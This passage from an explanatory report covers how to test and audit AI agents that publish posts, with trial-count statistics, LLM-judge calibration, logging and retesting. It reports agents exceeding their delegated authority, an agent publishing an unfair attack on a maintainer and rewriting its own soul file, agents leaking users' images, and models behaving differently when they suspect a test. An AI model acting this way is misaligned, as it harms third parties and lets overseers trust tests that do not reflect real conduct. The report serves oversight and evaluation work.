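Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the agent writes about. At $5 each, the 230 questions cost $1,150, or about $29 for every out-of-authority post they caught. That is a low price for catching accusations of misconduct but a high one for catching weak jokes. Some of the other 190 questions were also worth asking, because some authorised posts, like the one criticising matplotlib's policy, still justify a question.

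The principal may not stop a post even when the agent asks about it first, especially once approval fatigue sets in, so a developer should measure the principal's review separately.

The ten missed posts also need individual review. They might all be routine product announcements, or one might falsely claim that someone has a criminal record. Averages would hide this difference, so a useful test report would reproduce the worst posts in full.

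### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without an out-of-authority post. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing this:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an agent makes no out-of-authority statements in about 300 trials, testers still can't confidently rule out a rate of about 1%. A common shortcut for estimating the highest plausible rate is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials. At a 1% rate, an agent that posts twice a week would publish about one out-of-authority statement a year, while one that sends 10,000 replies a month would publish about 100 a month.

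The trials also have to differ from one another. Running ten stories 30 times each produces 300 results, but much less evidence about how the agent will handle something new than 300 separate stories would. Treating repeated runs as independent evidence can change a conclusion. AuthorizationBench had 91 pairs of tasks in which one version involved direct harm and the other didn't, and it ran each pair in 24 configurations. Agents breached their authority in 17.9% of runs with direct harm and 20.8% without. If all 2,184 matched runs counted as independent evidence, a gap this large would arise by chance only 0.2% of the time. With each pair counted once, the figure is 12%, so the apparent effect of harm could easily be due to chance.

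Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, which gave 720 combinations of agent and task. In 24.3% of these combinations, the agent exceeded its authority at least once. An agent that handles a situation properly in one test may not do so when it arises again.

### Whether agents behave differently in tests

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. An agent might leave an attack on the maintainer out of a test blog but publish it on a real one, or it might publish the attack in the test because it thinks the maintainer is fictional.

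The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness that it might be in a test affects its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes, compared with 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. But awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the expected response in a test, noted that the operator's instruction was explicit, and took the dangerous action.

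*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

An agent's soul file may also affect how readily it suspects that it is being tested. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gave agents different characters, and the one written to be wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being under evaluation. This is weak evidence, since each character answered each question only once, in a single long conversation. It is still a good reason to test an agent with the files it will actually use, because results for the bare model might not apply to one whose soul file includes "Don't stand down".

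Longer tests may help because they look more like normal work. In *SayDo*, models' reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test in 19% of single-turn episodes but only 6% of episodes where the model kept acting and seeing the results, though most of these cases came from one model. The best check on a test is to compare its failure rate with the rate auditors later find among real posts. If the real rate is much higher, the test was too easy, too artificial or both.

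### How far to trust an automated judge

People would take a long time to read every post from more than a thousand simulated runs, so developers use models as judges. AuthorizationBench used Claude Opus 5.5. To check the model's judgements, one person labelled 100 runs without seeing its verdicts, and the labels matched 97 of its decisions about authorisation.

That is a good result, but the judge only had to compare each run with a list of forbidden actions. Deciding whether "blog about your work" covers a complaint about a project's policy is harder, and nobody can write that list beforehand. The sample is also small, so three disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

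One of the disagreements shows how the harder cases arise. A principal had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows. The AI agent also included the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought the additions exceeded the instruction, while the judge accepted them as context. Broad instructions will produce many more such disputes.

A judge can also be useless despite a high rate of agreement with human auditors. If 50 of 1,000 posts are outside the agent's authority, a judge that clears every post will agree with a perfect human auditor 95% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore uses human-labelled examples to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad posts it flags) and specificity (the share of acceptable posts it clears).

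Suppose the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 97%. The judge flags 45 of the 50 bad posts and about 28 of the 950 acceptable ones, so it reports a failure rate of about 7.3% when the true rate is 5%. If x is the true rate, the rate the judge reports will be

0.90x + 0.03(1 − x) = 0.03 + 0.87x

A developer can recover x, the true rate of bad posts, by subtracting 0.03 from the reported rate and dividing by 0.87. The accuracy of the result depends on the estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate. If only five of 100 labelled posts are bad, the sensitivity estimate will be very imprecise, so it makes sense to label extra bad posts.

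The two rates can also differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of corrections to two models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. For example, a judge might spot one agent's blunt insults but miss another's polite insinuations. A developer comparing two agents therefore needs human labels for posts by both.

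### Recording why the agent published

After release, an auditor has to work out whether the agent had authority to publish a post when it did. This requires a record of the information the agent had at the time. For a kettle promotion that the appliance company's agent published before the recall, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement | The full text and picture, from the official account, day 40, 9:00 |
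| Instruction | "Post news about our products twice a week," from the marketing director, day 0 |
| Later messages | "Fewer exclamation marks, please," from the director, day 22 |
| Checks | The company's news page at 8:58, with no recall on it |
| Approval | None for this post |
| Versions | The model, harness, soul file and memory files in use |
| Aftermath | One question about the price, no complaints |

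As with approval requests, the software should fill in most of these entries. It should store them where the agent can't change them, and keep a copy outside the machine that runs the agent in case the operator deletes that machine, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

Keeping records also creates a privacy risk, because an agent that handles replies will log private messages from customers. The company should limit who can read these logs and how long it keeps them.

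### Finding mistakes after publication

An auditor can read every post that shows a warning sign, such as a named person or a promise, and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the appliance company's agent publishes 1,000 posts in three months, and 100 of them show a warning sign. The auditor reads those 100 and a random 45 of the other 900. If all 45 are fine, the shortcut from testing gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 45, or about 7%, on the share of bad posts, so as many as 60 of the 900 could still be outside the agent's authority. After a year of equally clean samples, the limit would be less than 2%, provided the agent and its instructions hadn't changed.

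Complaints reveal mistakes that sampling misses, and often reveal them sooner. Shambaugh, for example, recognised without an auditor's help that the post about him was unfair. But people complain about harm rather than a lack of authority, so a customer who gets an unauthorised discount will probably keep quiet. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of the runs with a breach came from tasks without direct harm, and few such breaches would lead anyone to complain.

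An account run by an agent should also list the address of a person to whom third parties can complain, and messages to that address shouldn't go through the agent. Otherwise, an agent told to "handle replies" might answer complaints about its own posts, and the principal would never see them.

Some mistakes come to light only when a company searches its own records. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites. Oduah (2026), in *OpenAI admits AI agents posted ChatGPT users' images online in error*, reports that the company hadn't known about the posts at the time. OpenAI gave a figure of 53, but according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), it was unclear whether this meant 53 images or 53 users. The company didn't say whether the images showed real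 people.

The links were not publicly listed, so the people whose images were posted had little chance of finding them and complaining. OpenAI found the postings during a review of its agents' past activity. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* describes teams searching internal logs and discovering previously unknown cases, in a review that would take months. OpenAI declined to give a date for the postings and would say only that they happened before it strengthened its safeguards in August, so at least some weeks probably passed before the disclosure.

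Without the logs, OpenAI might never have found the images. But logs only shorten the time a mistake stays online if somebody checks them. An automatic alert whenever an agent sends a file to an outside site might have led someone to the first image on the day it appeared. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI told reporters it couldn't link the images to user accounts. Removing that link protects users' privacy, but it presumably also prevented the company from warning the people affected.

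### Retesting after a change

When an operator changes the agent, past occasions for posting are good test cases. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a similar method for chat models. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. It uses these answers to forecast the new model's behaviour, then checks the forecasts against real use after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the forecasts were much better than the alternatives for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed substantially. The models also showed signs of recognising that they were being tested about as often as they do in real use, unlike in traditional tests.

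An operator could save the messages, files and web pages from each time the old agent considered posting, then give them to the new agent with its publish command connected to a private copy of the blog. The new agent needs the saved pages because a search of today's web would reveal a recall that hadn't yet happened when the old agent was deciding. The main weakness of this method is that the old agent's conduct shaped the situations being replayed. A new agent might start quarrels that the old one never had, so replaying the past can't replace the delayed test.

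Smaller changes to an agent's setup can matter as much as a new model, so they are also reasons to retest. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 19% in the third. When Chen cut compaction summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. An operator who shortens summaries to save money could therefore alter what the agent publishes without changing the model or the instruction.

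It is harder to schedule tests around changes to the soul file, since an agent like MJ Rathbun can rewrite the file at any hour. Whenever the text changes, the software can notify the operator, test the agent on a short set of saved occasions, and hold back any post that names a person until the operator has reviewed the results.
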